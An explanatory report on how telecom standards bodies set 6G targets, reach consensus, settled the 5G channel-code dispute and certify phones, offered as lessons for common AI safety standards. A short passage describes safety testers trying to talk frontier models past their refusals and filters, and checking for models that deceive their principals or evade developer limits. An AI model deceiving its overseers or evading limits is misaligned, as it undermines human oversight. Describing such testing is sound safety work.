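# Lessons from Telecom Standards Bodies for Common AI Safety Requirements

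## What do 3GPP, the GSMA and the ITU do?

A standard, or specification, is an agreed document stating what a product or process must do. Mobile telecommunications standards let phones, network equipment and networks from competing companies work together. Three international bodies do most of the work on these standards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, sets performance goals for each generation of mobile technology and coordinates the use of radio spectrum. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a partnership of regional standards organisations, writes the specifications. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, runs shared industry schemes, including the numbering system that identifies every phone. Separate certification forums decide which tests a phone must pass.

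Rivals run most of this system, which is why it has drawn attention in artificial intelligence, where the developers of the most capable models were planning their own common standards bodies in 2026. Following one phone is the easiest way to see how the telecom bodies divide the work. Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a handset for the first 6G networks around 2030. The early steps are happening now, and the path of a 5G phone is the best guide to the later ones.

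### The goals and the spectrum

Work on a new generation of phones begins with a list of performance requirements. In February 2026 the ITU's expert group for mobile systems, Working Party 5D, agreed by consensus on 20 draft requirements for 6G, which the ITU calls IMT-2030. Seven are new to this generation, according to the ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026). The requirements set minimum performance levels for the radio interface, the rules by which a phone and a base station exchange signals. Engineers can choose how to reach those levels, and reaching them does not guarantee how a network will perform once it is built. The working party's parent, Study Group 5, was due to consider the draft for approval on 1 December 2026.

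In June 2026 the working party finalised draft evaluation guidelines for checking proposed technologies against the requirements. Samsung Research's *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization* compares the requirements to an exam paper and the guidelines to a fair way of grading it. The evaluation covers the design of a whole radio technology, not individual phones.

The ITU's other task concerns the radio spectrum. Transmitters on the same frequency can interfere with each other, and radio waves cross borders, so states govern the spectrum by treaty. World Radiocommunication Conferences revise that treaty, the Radio Regulations, every three or four years. The process is deliberately slow, and the ITU sets the general scope of each conference's agenda four to six years ahead. According to IEEE Techblog's *Roles of 3GPP and ITU-R WP 5D in the IMT 2030/6G standards*, the 2023 conference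 in Dubai chose only which bands to study as candidates for 2027 and beyond. The manufacturer of the 6G phone therefore does not yet know which frequencies its handset will transmit on.

States make the final decisions at the ITU, which has 194 member states alongside more than a thousand companies, universities and other organisations. According to ITU's *Your Gateway to Shaping the Future of Global Radio Spectrum Management*, a member company can help draft technical recommendations and its staff can lead study groups, but it can take part in treaty conferences only as an observer or inside its country's delegation. The member states also elect the secretary-general. Doreen Bogdan-Martin won her second term with 164 of the 173 votes cast in Doha, Pham reports in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*.

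### The specification

The ITU sets out how well a 6G link must perform, and 3GPP works out how to build one. The seven standards organisations behind 3GPP, two from Japan and one each from the United States, China, Europe, India and South Korea, decide its scope and general policy. Member companies supply the technical content. According to 3GPP, their engineers bring written contributions to working groups and then to quarterly plenary meetings. Competing firms therefore write the specifications together, by consensus where they can. The specifications cover the radio link, the core network that routes calls and data, and the services that run on top. 3GPP began in 1998 to work only on third-generation systems, and it kept the name when its remit grew.

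3GPP issues its specifications in Releases, batches of features that it freezes on a set date so that manufacturers can build to a stable specification. It works on several Releases at once and tries to keep each compatible with those before and after it, so that phones already in use continue to work. The first 6G specifications belong to Release 21. In *6G standards take shape while 5G investment continues*, Mercer (2026) gives December 2028 as the date for freezing that Release's functions and March 2029 for freezing its encodings and interfaces, the exact formats in which equipment exchanges messages. Microwave Journal's *First 6G RAN Study Approved* reports that 3GPP agreed on this timeline in June 2026, together with its first study of what 6G radio has to do. The study's requirements already include testing and conformance, more than two years before the specification will be finished.

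A frozen 3GPP specification has "no legal standing" by itself, according to 3GPP's *Generations of Mobile Standards*, and becomes an official standard only when one of the regional partners publishes it as its own. The radio part also goes back to the ITU. 3GPP can submit it as a candidate for 6G between February 2027 and February 2029. Independent groups evaluate it against the 20 requirements, and the member states review the resulting recommendation. IEEE Techblog expects approval in late 2030 or early 2031. It does not expect 3GPP to send the ITU its core network, signalling or security specifications, since 3GPP did not do so for 5G.

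The ITU's approval counts for less than its place at the end of the process might suggest. Its 5G standard includes two radio technologies besides the main 3GPP one, but according to IEEE Techblog, operators have not deployed one of them widely and have not deployed the other at all. This suggests that the 3GPP specification carries weight because nearly everybody else builds to it.

### The tests

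Once the specification is frozen, the manufacturer builds a prototype and has to show that it follows the text. A conformance test checks one product against the written specification. Engineers divide the work into test cases, each a procedure with a defined set-up, steps and pass criterion. In a typical test case, a laboratory connects the phone to a simulated base station, orders it to move to a neighbouring cell, and checks that the phone sends the correct reply within the time allowed. An interoperability test checks that products from different makers work together, so the laboratory tries the same phone on a real network that contains another company's equipment. A phone can pass every conformance test and still fail an interoperability test, for example because two companies have read an ambiguous sentence in the specification differently.

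Two industry forums, PTCRB and the Global Certification Forum (GCF), certify phones; 3GPP does not. Certification is a formal statement by a scheme that a product or process has met its requirements. Wireless operators set up PTCRB in 1997 to verify that phones met the second-generation standards of the day. CTIA Certification, an American industry programme, now administers it, and a company can have a device certified without being a member, according to PTCRB's *About* page. GCF dates from 1999 and has more than 350 members among operators, device manufacturers and the test industry, according to its *About* page. Its members choose which test cases a device has to pass, and it keeps a database of those cases and of the test equipment that laboratories may use for them. PTCRB concentrates on the North American frequency bands and GCF on the rest, and each recognises the other's test data,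 according to Bureau Veritas' *PTCRB and GCF Testing*.

The forums leave testing to laboratories, which need accreditation. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or auditor is competent to test or audit, while a certificate goes to the phone that passes the tests. SGS's *GCF Certification* explains that GCF accepts results only from test organisations that it has recognised and that hold an ISO qualification, an international mark of competence. SGS and Bureau Veritas both sell such tests. Competence in one kind of test does not imply competence in another, and GSMA's *7Layers qualifies as GCF Recognised Test Organisation* reports that GCF's scheme has separate categories for conformance testing and for field trials and interoperability testing.

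Both certification programmes are voluntary in that no law requires them. GSMA's *IoT Device Certification Landscape* (2019), a guide for makers of connected devices, lists industry certification as one of three kinds of checks, alongside regulatory approvals and individual operators' own tests. The division of work between the state and the industry has changed over time. European law once required type approval, an official clearance of each phone model, and national authorities issued identity numbers as part of it. Europe dropped the requirement in 1999, and the industry then needed its own certification programme and a new way to number its devices, according to GSMA's *TAC Allocation Process Rest of the World* (2018). GCF appeared in the same year. At least in Europe, industry certification therefore took over from a working public system that already checked phones before they went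 on sale.

### The identity number and the audit

The job of numbering went to the GSMA. GSMA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the association's mission as "representing, promoting, serving and unifying mobile operators", so its core members are the companies that buy network equipment and connect the phones.

Every type of device that connects to a mobile network needs an eight-digit Type Allocation Code. The GSMA's *TAC Allocation* page explains that this code forms the first part of the IMEI, the 15-digit number that identifies each individual phone. China and India have their own procedures. Elsewhere, if the GSMA's 2018 rules still hold, the manufacturer of the 6G handset would first register with a reporting body, an organisation that the GSMA has appointed. On request, the manufacturer would send proof that it exists, owns the brand and has authorised the person applying. The reporting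 body would check the papers, which should take no more than five working days. The manufacturer would then apply for a code for this one model. Each code covers a million handsets. A version in another colour can share the code, but any other change to the model's appearance requires a new one.

The GSMA's list of documents does not include a test report. The code identifies a phone's model and the company responsible for it, but doesn't show whether the phone is any good. The information is still useful, because the GSMA's database feeds a "white list" that operators use to monitor the devices on their networks, and some governments allow a phone onto a network only if its number is genuine.

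The SIM, whether a card or a built-in chip, needs a different kind of check because it holds the secret keys by which a network recognises its subscriber. Even thorough laboratory testing of a finished SIM can't show whether someone at the factory copied the keys. Checking for that requires a process audit, which reviews how a company develops and maintains its products. The GSMA runs such audits for SIM suppliers through its Security Accreditation Scheme, which assesses suppliers rather than laboratories. According to GSMA's *Assurance Services* page, one shared audit saves each operator the cost of its own and saves the supplier from repeated audits. A sister scheme for network equipment audits vendors and also tests their products against a security baseline that experts from the GSMA and 3GPP drew up.

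### Compatibility and safety

Most of what the phone has gone through serves compatibility, which means making products work together. Phones also have to meet safety standards, which limit harm, such as the limits on how much radio energy a handset may deposit in its user's body. A phone that departs from the 3GPP specification may fail to connect, and its maker will probably find that out before any inspector does. But a phone that exceeds the radiation limit makes calls as well as any other, and might even hold a weak signal better, so its maker has little commercial reason to comply unless a law, a buyer or a court provides one.

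Not all telecom standards are about compatibility. A device that transmits outside its band may work well for its owner while ruining reception for the neighbours. The Radio Regulations, the part of the system based on a treaty between states, exist to prevent such interference. Security is similar, since a badly protected base station still connects calls. In both cases the product works and the harm falls partly on others, which makes them closer to the problem of AI safety than the 3GPP specification is.

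Galmar's *Achieving Global AI Governance*, an opinion piece written ahead of the Paris AI summit of February 2025, asked why a world that wants AI deployed as widely as mobile phones should not follow 3GPP's example. Galmar, who worked on 3G handsets from 2003 to 2005 and later became a university teacher in Taiwan, is wary of the idea. He writes that safety standards addressed the fear of radio waves, but he does not recall reading any document that assessed the technology's wider social risks, and he now sees students who cannot leave their phones alone. One junior engineer's memory is weak evidence of what 3GPP considered, and Galmar accepts that governments and service providers share the responsibility. But his account is consistent with 3GPP's remit, which was to describe a complete mobile system and gave it no particular reason to study how that system would affect its users.

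A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write, program and carry out long tasks with software tools. Safety testers check whether it has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They test its safeguards by trying to persuade it to comply with requests it would normally refuse, or by trying to get requests past the filters around it. They also look for undesired behaviour that no user asked for, such as deceiving the people it works for or evading its developer's limits.

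Those tests don't check whether one company's model works with another's. A developer can sell a model that connects to no rival's product, and a model that fails a safety test may still serve most customers well. In telecoms, the manufacturer's own interest in following the specification clearly depends on compatibility. Accredited laboratories, shared audits and a register of who is responsible for each model may not, because the SIM audits and identity numbers already work without testing whether anything connects. Test cases would also be harder to write, since engineers can specify exactly what a phone must do when it changes cells but would find it much harder to specify an equivalent for deception.

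## How do competing firms agree on one mobile standard?

The companies that write mobile standards compete for the same customers, and several own patents on competing technical solutions. To reach agreement, they settle how well a new generation must perform before they argue about its design, divide the design into small decisions with deadlines, and hold a formal vote only as a last resort. They still get stuck sometimes, as in 2016, when they split into camps over the error-correcting codes for 5G. How they resolved that dispute is a better guide to the system than the rulebook alone.

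### Targets before designs

For 5G, the ITU set the targets in a report numbered M.2410 and the methods for checking them in a companion report, M.2412. It started from eight broad capabilities, such as fast data and short delays, and turned them into 13 technical requirements in ITU's *Minimum requirements related to technical performance for IMT-2020 radio interface(s)* (2017). The ITU approved the final report in November 2017. According to TelecomTV's *ITU agrees on key 5G performance requirements for IMT-2020*, the main values were these:

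| Requirement | To the phone | From the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Peak data rate | 20 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
| User experienced data rate | 100 Mbit/s | 50 Mbit/s |
| Peak spectral efficiency | 30 bit/s per Hz | 15 bit/s per Hz |
| Delay on the radio link (mobile broadband) | 4 ms | 4 ms |

The peak rate is the most that one user could get under perfect conditions with the whole channel free, so a technology can meet the 20 Gbit/s target even if no ordinary customer ever gets that speed. The user experienced rate is the speed that all but the slowest 5% of users should reach. Spectral efficiency is how much data a design can send per second in each hertz of spectrum, and the peak rate equals bandwidth times peak spectral efficiency. At 30 bit/s per hertz, a design needs about 667 MHz of spectrum to reach 20 Gbit/s. The widest 5G channel in the mid-range frequencies is 100 MHz, according to Ericsson's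 *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions*, so a design would have to combine about seven of them or move to higher frequencies.

These targets are easier to agree on than the design because they don't specify a technology. A company can accept 20 Gbit/s without conceding anything about whose method will deliver it. The targets still matter commercially, since a higher number can make everyone's chips more expensive or suit one company's research. In its proposal for the 6G targets, 6G-IA (2025), a European industry association, suggested a peak rate to the phone of 20 to 50 Gbit/s, the low end of which is the 5G target. It explained that its ranges showed how far its members agreed, and that no member should be taken to accept every value in a range.

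In January 2026, eight rivals (Nokia, Apple, Huawei, InterDigital, Qualcomm, Samsung, Ericsson and ZTE) filed a joint paper, ITU's *Technical performance requirements for IMT-2030* (2026). The next month, Working Party 5D reviewed 16 contributions on the subject and agreed on the 20 draft requirements, according to IEEE ComSoc's *IMT-2030 (“6G”) Minimum Technology Performance Requirements for Radio Interface Technologies* (2026). The joint paper suggests that these companies had done much of their bargaining before the meeting.

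### From proposal to frozen text

3GPP's members design the standard and divide the work among three technical groups, one for the radio network, one for the core network and terminals, and one for the system as a whole. Each group has its own working groups.

3GPP's Working Procedures (2025) require at least four members to support a new work item, the formal task of writing or changing a specification, and expect them to contribute to it. Since this rule counts members and not corporate groups, four subsidiaries of one company could in principle qualify. The technical group approves the item, and a coordination group above it then adopts the item unless a member or partner raises a substantial objection. For a large subject, members usually start with a study item, which compares possible solutions and ends in a report.

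The work then goes through three stages. Sensing, for example, is a proposed 6G function that would let a network detect objects by their radio reflections. In stage 1, members would describe the service, such as locating a drone near an airport for an operator. In stage 2, they would decide which parts of the network collect and process the reflections. In stage 3, they would specify the protocols, including the messages those parts exchange. A last step fixes the encoding of each message.

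*3GPP Release 20* (Jain, 2026) lists a date for every stage of the release's 5G work: June 2025 for freezing stage 1, September 2026 for completing stage 2, March 2027 for stage 3 and June 2027 for the encodings. Jain, an Intel engineer, chairs 3GPP's system group. The release also includes 6G work, but only studies.

Between these dates, delegates debate each other's written contributions in working groups. A working group agrees to a change, its parent group approves it, and 3GPP records the decision on every document, according to *Why standards exist, and who writes them*, an online guide to the rules. When the pandemic forced the groups to work remotely, the busiest received more than 1,000 emails a day at their peak, according to 3GPP's *Release 17 timeline agreed*.

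Once a specification is stable enough, members can alter it only through a change request, a document that sets out the exact correction. Any member may submit one, and the technical group approves, rejects or postpones the whole request, according to *How standards actually get made*. After a freeze, members can still make corrections but can't add features. *What SA#112 decided*, a guide to the system group's June 2026 plenary, explains that 3GPP calls a release "closed" when it will accept no changes. That plenary dealt with 689 change requests by one count, according to *What it did, and what the record will not say*.

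Correcting frozen text is risky because companies have already built equipment that follows it. If two phone makers have interpreted an ambiguous timer rule differently, a change request that settles the meaning makes one company's phones noncompliant, even though they worked before the change. *What SA#112 decided* reports that the June plenary asked working groups to take care with such changes, "especially given the existing commercial deployments."

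### Consensus and the 71% vote

3GPP's groups must seek consensus on everything, including the specifications. 3GPP defines consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. This definition leaves much to the judgment of the chair, who may ask for a show of hands and decides whether to call a formal vote.

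A proposal passes a formal vote if at least 71% of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, are in favour, so opponents can block it with more than 29%. They need fewer votes when turnout is low. A vote at a meeting needs a quorum of 30% of the eligible members, so if 300 members are eligible, 90 votes can be enough. In that case, 27 opponents, or 9% of the eligible members, can block the proposal.

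Large companies often join 3GPP through several subsidiaries, each with a vote. Since 2024, 3GPP has capped the votes of one corporate group at 16 in any ballot, with no more than eight through any one regional partner. Two groups at the cap would together have 32 votes, still enough to block a ballot of 100 because approval requires 71%. 3GPP kept the threshold and the caps in the January 2026 edition of its procedures.

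When members must choose between two designs, the chair has to split the choice into two yes-or-no votes and decides which to hold first. If 60 of 100 members will accept only design A and 40 will accept only design B, both fall short of the threshold and 3GPP has no standard. If 75 would take either design over further delay, whichever design the chair puts to a vote first passes. Companies care who chairs a group partly because the order can decide the outcome.

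In most 3GPP deadlocks, a clear majority favours one approach and a small minority keeps objecting. The chair can then declare the majority's approach a "working agreement", a tentative decision that lets work continue. Opponents have until seven days before the next eligible meeting to challenge it. If nobody does, the agreement stands. A challenge leads to a formal vote with no quorum requirement, and if the agreement gets less than 71%, the group has to reverse every change it made based on it.

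The minority needs the same share of the votes as before, but it now has to act while the majority continues the work. 3GPP also publishes each challenge on its website, so a company can't delay the work quietly. A group with 10% of the votes can object for a while but will probably lose, whereas the majority has to persuade a group with a third of the votes or offer it concessions. The outcome of the contest over 5G's channel codes depended on that kind of bargaining.

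### The choice of 5G channel codes

Radio noise corrupts some of the bits that a phone receives. A channel code adds redundant bits before transmission so that the receiver can find and correct the errors. Good codes come close to the theoretical limit on how much data a noisy channel can carry, but the decoder also has to be fast, small and energy-efficient. The code is built into the chips of every phone and base station, so 3GPP had to choose it early in the design of 5G.

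Turbo codes, which French researchers presented in 1993, already carried data in 3G and 4G. Engineers knew them well, and they adapted easily to messages of different lengths. The French operator Orange, a prominent supporter, argued for an improved version. The weakness of turbo codes was speed, because a turbo decoder passes repeatedly over a block of data in a way that is hard to split into parallel tasks. This was awkward for a system with a target of 20 Gbit/s.

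Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes date from Robert Gallager's work in the early 1960s and were already in use in Wi-Fi. The decoder runs a large number of simple checks, many at the same time, so it can reach high speeds with a reasonable amount of circuitry. Qualcomm and Samsung were among the main backers of LDPC codes. Critics doubted the codes would do as well on short blocks, and the codes needed careful design to handle the many block lengths mobile networks use.

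Polar codes were the newest candidate, published in 2009 by Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish engineer, with a proof that they reach the theoretical limit as blocks grow very long. Huawei invested heavily in them and led the campaign for them. With an improved decoder, they also performed very well on short blocks, which the proof does not cover. But the standard decoder works out the bits one after another, which slows it down on long blocks. Engineers also had little experience implementing polar codes in hardware.

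RAN1, the working group for the physical radio signal, made the decision. In Lisbon in October 2016, it chose LDPC codes for large blocks of mobile broadband data. LDPC, polar and turbo codes all remained candidates for small blocks, and the group agreed only that the boundary between small and large would lie between 128 and 1,024 bits. In Reno the following month, it chose LDPC codes for the small data blocks as well. It chose polar codes for the control channel, which carries short messages that control, for instance, when a phone transmits. It did not adopt turbo codes for the new 5G radio.

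There was a sound technical case for using different codes for data and control messages. Data comes in long blocks at high speed, where parallel decoding helps, while control messages are short, so polar codes do well and a slower decoder matters less. But the split also gave something to both remaining camps, each of which had patent interests, and it means every 5G phone needs two kinds of decoder when a single code might have been enough. It is hard to tell how much of the result came from engineering and how much from bargaining. Every company could run the same simulations, which narrowed the argument, but they still had to judge how much weight to give to chip area, flexibility or familiarity.

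The compromise was possible because the firms could split the choice of code between data and control channels, which are separate, so a phone can use a different code on each without losing compatibility. The compromise has also lasted, and Ericsson reports that 3GPP agreed by June 2026 to reuse the 5G codes largely unchanged in 6G.

### How the ITU judged the 5G candidates

A finished 3GPP design still had to pass the ITU's examination. The ITU invited proposals for 5G in March 2016 and stopped accepting them in July 2019. Each proponent had to fill in a set of templates and evaluate its own technology against the requirements. Outside bodies, which the ITU calls independent evaluation groups, then checked the candidates with the methods in M.2412. Evaluators could check some requirements just by reading the design, some by a calculation such as the one for peak rate above, and others by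 simulating a network full of users, so nobody had to build a real network.

ITU's *The outcome of the evaluation, consensus building and decision* (2020) records seven submissions, two of which duplicated 3GPP's technology. 3GPP made two submissions, one for its new 5G radio alone and one for a set that combined the radio with 4G technology. South Korea's submission was technically identical to 3GPP's new radio, and China's was identical to the new radio plus one part of the set, so the ITU applied the same evaluations to them. The other three came from TSDSI, the Indian standards organisation; ETSI, its European counterpart, jointly with the DECT Forum, an industry group; and Nufront, a Chinese chip company.

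Fifteen evaluation groups registered, but one withdrew and another sent no report, so the ITU considered thirteen reports. Ten covered 3GPP's new radio and seven covered its combined set. All of them confirmed that 3GPP's technology met the minimum requirements in five test environments, from indoor offices to rural areas.

The independent evaluation groups were outside the ITU, but one belonged to ATIS and another to TTA, the American and South Korean standards organisations, which are among 3GPP's seven partners. Both groups evaluated 3GPP's submissions, and the Telecom Centres of Excellence in India evaluated the Indian one. This doesn't prove that the results were wrong, because the ITU had fixed the methods beforehand, several groups repeated the work, and others could check the calculations. The protection against bias came mostly from the common method and open results, and less from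 the evaluators' independence from the candidates.

Of the remaining candidates, the ITU accepted TSDSI's technology in the first edition of its 5G recommendation, in February 2021. This was a variant of 3GPP's technology with changes meant for large rural cells, and TSDSI and 3GPP later merged the two designs. The ITU gave the DECT and Nufront proposals more time for evaluation. It accepted DECT, which grew out of a standard for cordless phones, in the second edition, in February 2022. It did not accept Nufront's technology.

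At least one reader doubts that the examination was strict. In a comment under IEEE ComSoc's article on the 6G requirements, the reader claimed, without giving measurements, that none of the accepted technologies met the 5G targets for ultra-reliable service, which included a delay of no more than one millisecond. The evaluation reports on 3GPP's technology concluded that it did meet them. But the reports assessed designs, and a design can meet a target in calculations long before any operator runs a network that meets it.

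### Where 6G stood in late 2026

The ITU had drafted its requirements and evaluation guidelines for 6G and was waiting for proposals. 3GPP was still mostly at the study stage, with 14 6G studies under way in June 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21*. GSMA's *6G Progress Report* says 3GPP had also approved its first formal 6G work item at a plenary in Fukuoka. Qualcomm (2026) expects the work item for the 6G radio to follow in March 2027.

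By June, members had already made some of the decisions that are hardest to reverse. They had agreed on the basic waveforms, the range of channel widths, the radio frame structure and the codes, because chip designers need to know these early. Most of the choices stay close to 5G. In *Building the 6G standard*, Qualcomm's vice president for technical standards describes 5G technology as the foundation of the 6G radio and says the debate is now moving to enhancements, device requirements and deployment choices (Montojo, 2026). Reusing 5G methods leaves fewer occasions for a contest like the one in 2016, but it also favours the companies whose methods are already in the standard.

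The move from 5G to 6G was less settled. Early 5G phones stayed connected to the 4G core network and used 5G as an addition. Ericsson calls this a mistake because it held back features that need a 5G core. The baseline for 6G is a network that runs on its own. 3GPP was studying until September whether that would be enough for operators that have to run 5G and 6G side by side. The groups also needed a shared vocabulary, and the June plenary approved an initial set of basic 6G terms for all of them to use, according to Microwave Journal.

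### What made agreement possible

Companies agree on a common mobile standard because each of them gains from it. A manufacturer can sell one phone design in most of the world, and an operator can make suppliers compete for its business. The voting rules could not have produced a common standard among companies that preferred to go their own way. Some have given up their own technologies to get these benefits. In 2008, Qualcomm dropped Ultra Mobile Broadband, its candidate for the fourth generation, and backed 3GPP's LTE. TSDSI, India's telecom standards body, won the ITU's approval for a separate design but still merged it into 3GPP's.

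The companies also meet often. The guide *Why standards exist, and who writes them* counts 4,371 3GPP meetings between 1998 and mid-2028, including those already scheduled. In late 2026, radio delegates are due to meet in Maastricht in August, Madrid in September, South Korea in October, Calgary in November and Boston in December. A company that blocks a rival's proposal at one meeting may need that rival's support at the next. The voting rules also encourage regular attendance, because a member gains a vote only by attending repeatedly and loses it after missing three ordinary face-to-face meetings in a row. Repeated dealings make it easier to trade concessions across subjects and years, although the same familiarity can help insiders keep newcomers out.

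Measurable performance limited what members could argue about. Delay is measured in milliseconds and data rates in bits per second, and two laboratories that use the same model of a radio channel should get similar answers. Members could therefore agree on a target first and then test designs against it. The code dispute shows that people who accept the same measurements can still weigh them differently, but members at least knew what they disagreed about. Where no accepted measure exists, as with a model's tendency to deceive, rival developers would have to argue about how to measure it and about the results at the same time.

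Deadlines gave every firm a reason to avoid delay. A chip maker that holds out for its favourite feature risks holding up its own products, and a feature that misses one release can often go into the next, so losing an argument need not be final. 3GPP can also move the dates. During the pandemic, it postponed Release 17 but kept the content that members had approved in December 2019. For Release 21, the GSMA's report on meetings up to April 2026 listed March 2028 as the end of stage 2. The timeline that 3GPP approved in June sets a target of 80% of the work by then and puts the freeze in June 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc. The members agreed on the new date, and operators and manufacturers could plan around it.

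## How is a phone shown to conform to the standard?

To test whether a phone follows 3GPP's specifications, engineers need separate documents that describe the tests and machines that can run the tests. 3GPP writes these documents and much of the test software, and equipment makers build the machines. Laboratories then run the tests required by the two certification forums, GCF and PTCRB. Each step depends on the one before, and manufacturers have more than once finished phones before the tests were ready.

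### From a requirement to a test case

RAN5, one of 3GPP's 16 active working groups, writes the conformance tests for phones and other devices. *Testing the conformance of mobile devices implemented based on the 3GPP standards* (Genoud, 2026) describes the process. When another group finishes a feature, RAN5 can start work on tests for it if enough companies are interested. Its delegates search the specification for requirements, which usually contain the word "shall" or "should", and turn each one they select into a test purpose, which states what a test must establish. They then group the test purposes into test cases and write the steps in ordinary prose.

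For example, an ordinary 4G phone's maximum transmit power must be 23 dBm, give or take 2 decibels, in most frequency bands. Because dBm is a logarithmic measure of power relative to one milliwatt, the target is about 200 milliwatts and the permitted range is 126 to 316. Too much power can interfere with other channels or systems, and too little reduces the phone's coverage area, according to 3GPP's *6.2.2 UE Maximum Output Power*.

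To run the test, a laboratory connects the phone's antenna socket to a system simulator, a machine that imitates the network. The simulator repeatedly sends the phone commands to raise its power, waits at least 200 milliseconds for it to reach the maximum, and then measures the average power for at least one millisecond. The laboratory repeats this at three frequencies within the band, with three channel widths and two ways of allocating the channel, and under five combinations of temperature and supply voltage, so this one requirement can take 90 measurements in a typical band.

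### Turning protocol tests into software

Other requirements concern the messages that a phone and a network exchange. Two companies could program the same written test differently and reach different verdicts on the same phone, so 3GPP also publishes these protocol tests as code. RAN5 has delegated the programming to a team called Task Force 160 (TF160), which has done this work since June 2000, according to the team's leader, Genoud, in *Ensuring Device Compliance to Standards*. In 2026 the team had 22 experts in six countries, on loan from 3GPP member companies that include makers of phones, chips and test equipment.

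The team writes in TTCN-3, a programming language that ETSI, the European standards organisation, designed for testing. A TTCN-3 program specifies the messages that the simulated network sends, the replies that count as correct and the time allowed for them, and it determines the verdict. PTCRB's *Program Management Document* (2025) lists a 5G protocol test as a way to check a phone's software version. In this test, the phone identifies itself to the simulated network, and the laboratory checks that the reply contains the right version number. The written test remains the specification, and ETSI describes the code as a "standardized reference implementation" of it.

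Before 3GPP releases a test program, engineers run it on a simulator against a real device of a kind meant for commercial use. If the run fails, the fault may lie in the device, the simulator, the program or the written test, and the engineers can propose corrections to the last two. This check is somewhat circular, because the program will later be used to test phones. If the phone's designers and the test's programmers have misread the specification in the same way, the run will succeed and the mistake will go unnoticed. Trying the test on phones from several manufacturers makes this less likely.

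TF160 maintains about 7,000 test cases, and anybody can download the code. Manufacturers can run them in-house on the same kinds of machines certification laboratories use, so a well-prepared company should know how its phone will perform before certification.

Test-equipment companies build the code into their own simulators. Each company must then have every test validated on its platform, to confirm that the platform runs the test properly, accurately and repeatably. For *How GCF supports the 5G device ecosystem*, Hill interviewed two GCF managers in 2019, when the first 5G devices were emerging. They counted about 6,000 test cases for 5G across its configurations and bands, compared with about 9,000 for all earlier generations together, although the older figure left out combinations of bands. GCF had validated only a small fraction of the 5G tests by then, according to its general manager,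 Lars Nielsen.

GCF announced the start of its 5G work in January 2018, according to 3GPP's *5G device certification* (2018). By the end of 2020 it had certified more than 150 devices with the new 5G test suites. Reaching that scale took nearly three years, even though the forum, the test writers and the equipment makers all had long experience with earlier generations.

### Measurement error and the pass limit

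No machine measures power exactly, so 3GPP sets a maximum measurement uncertainty for each test, a range that should contain the test system's error in 95% of cases. It may also add a test tolerance, which loosens the pass limit to allow for this error. In the 4G power test, the requirement is 23 dBm ± 2 dB, but a tolerance of 0.7 dB lets a phone pass if its measured power is within 23 dBm ± 2.7 dB.

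The effect is easiest to see at the upper limit. The requirement allows 25 dBm and the test allows 25.7. If the machine's error stays within 0.7 dB, three phones would fare as follows:

| True power | Meets the requirement? | Possible readings | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9 dBm | Yes | 24.2 to 25.6 dBm | Pass |
| 25.5 dBm | No | 24.8 to 26.2 dBm | Pass or fail |
| 26.5 dBm | No | 25.8 to 27.2 dBm | Fail |

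3GPP's *F.2 Interpretation of measurement results (normative)* calls this principle "Never fail a good DUT" (device under test). It applies when the tolerance equals the permitted uncertainty. The manufacturer gets the benefit of the doubt, and other users of the spectrum bear the risk that a bad phone passes. A phone transmitting at just under 26.4 dBm, almost 40% more power than the requirement allows, could still pass if the machine read low. For some other tests, 3GPP sets the tolerance to zero and calls the principle "Shared Risk". The pass limit is then the requirement itself, so measurement error can make a good phone fail or a bad one pass.

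A laboratory may use a less accurate machine, but must then tighten the limit. If the machine's uncertainty is 1.0 dB instead of 0.7, the laboratory lowers the upper limit by the extra 0.3 dB and fails any phone that reads above 25.4 dBm. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by looking for the laboratory with the worst equipment.

Test equipment makers help decide how much error is acceptable. *FR1 MUs up to 7.125GHz* (2025), a change request from the equipment maker Keysight, proposed uncertainty values for 5G tests at higher frequencies. In the 5G version of the power test, the permitted error below 3 GHz is 0.7 dB on channels up to 40 MHz wide and 1.4 dB on wider ones. Keysight marked some values for other tests as provisional because R&S, a rival equipment maker, had asked for more time to evaluate them. Some existing values above 6 GHz rested on a single company's analysis, and RAN5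 planned to revisit them once other companies had done their own. Equipment makers have an interest in generous values because these make their machines easier to build, and the main safeguard is that competitors check the values.

Receiver tests also need a statistical pass criterion, because any phone will get some data wrong when the signal is weak. 3GPP's *TS 38.521-1* (2022) requires a 5G phone to achieve at least 95% of the maximum throughput at a specified weak signal level. The laboratory sends blocks of data and counts those the phone fails to receive. In the 4G version of this method, the limit is a 5% error rate, according to 3GPP's *G.2 Statistical testing of receiver characteristics*.

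3GPP's *G.7 Theory to derive the numbers in Table G.2.4-1 (Informative)* places a phone whose true error rate is exactly at the 5% limit in an undecided area. To avoid this, 3GPP defines a "bad" phone as one with an error rate of 7.5%, or 1.5 times the limit. The laboratory passes a phone when it is 95% confident that the phone is better than a bad one, and fails it when it is 95% confident that the error rate is above 5%.

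The chance that a bad phone receives *n* blocks in a row without an error is 0.925 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% at 39 blocks. A laboratory that looked at the results only once could therefore pass a phone after 39 perfect blocks. In practice, the laboratory may look repeatedly and stop as soon as the result is clear, which saves time with very good and very bad phones. But repeated looks give a bad phone more chances to pass by luck, so 3GPP has to demand stronger evidence at each look. A phone with a true error rate of 6% may still pass even though it breaks the requirement, but 3GPP has worked out how often such mistakes should happen.

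### How GCF and PTCRB differ

Both forums draw on 3GPP's test cases. CTTL's *Introduction of Typical global certification system* (2015), a set of training slides from a Chinese test laboratory, compares the two forums as they were then. PTCRB's own document gives its current rules.

| | GCF | PTCRB |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | The GSM Association and phone makers, 1999 | American operators, 1997 |
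| Who decides | Operators and manufacturers, by a majority of each if they cannot agree unanimously (2015) | A mixed working group by consensus, with operators settling disputes |
| Field trials | On five combinations of network equipment (2015) | None (2015) |
| Basis of the certificate | The manufacturer's declaration, with random inspections (2015) | A report from an authorised laboratory |

GCF's voting rules gave manufacturers as a group a veto over the requirements for their own phones. Laboratories and test equipment makers could attend as observers but could not vote. Hill reports that, within these rules, GCF's operators pick the test cases that matter most for networks in service or under construction and try to keep the whole set affordable.

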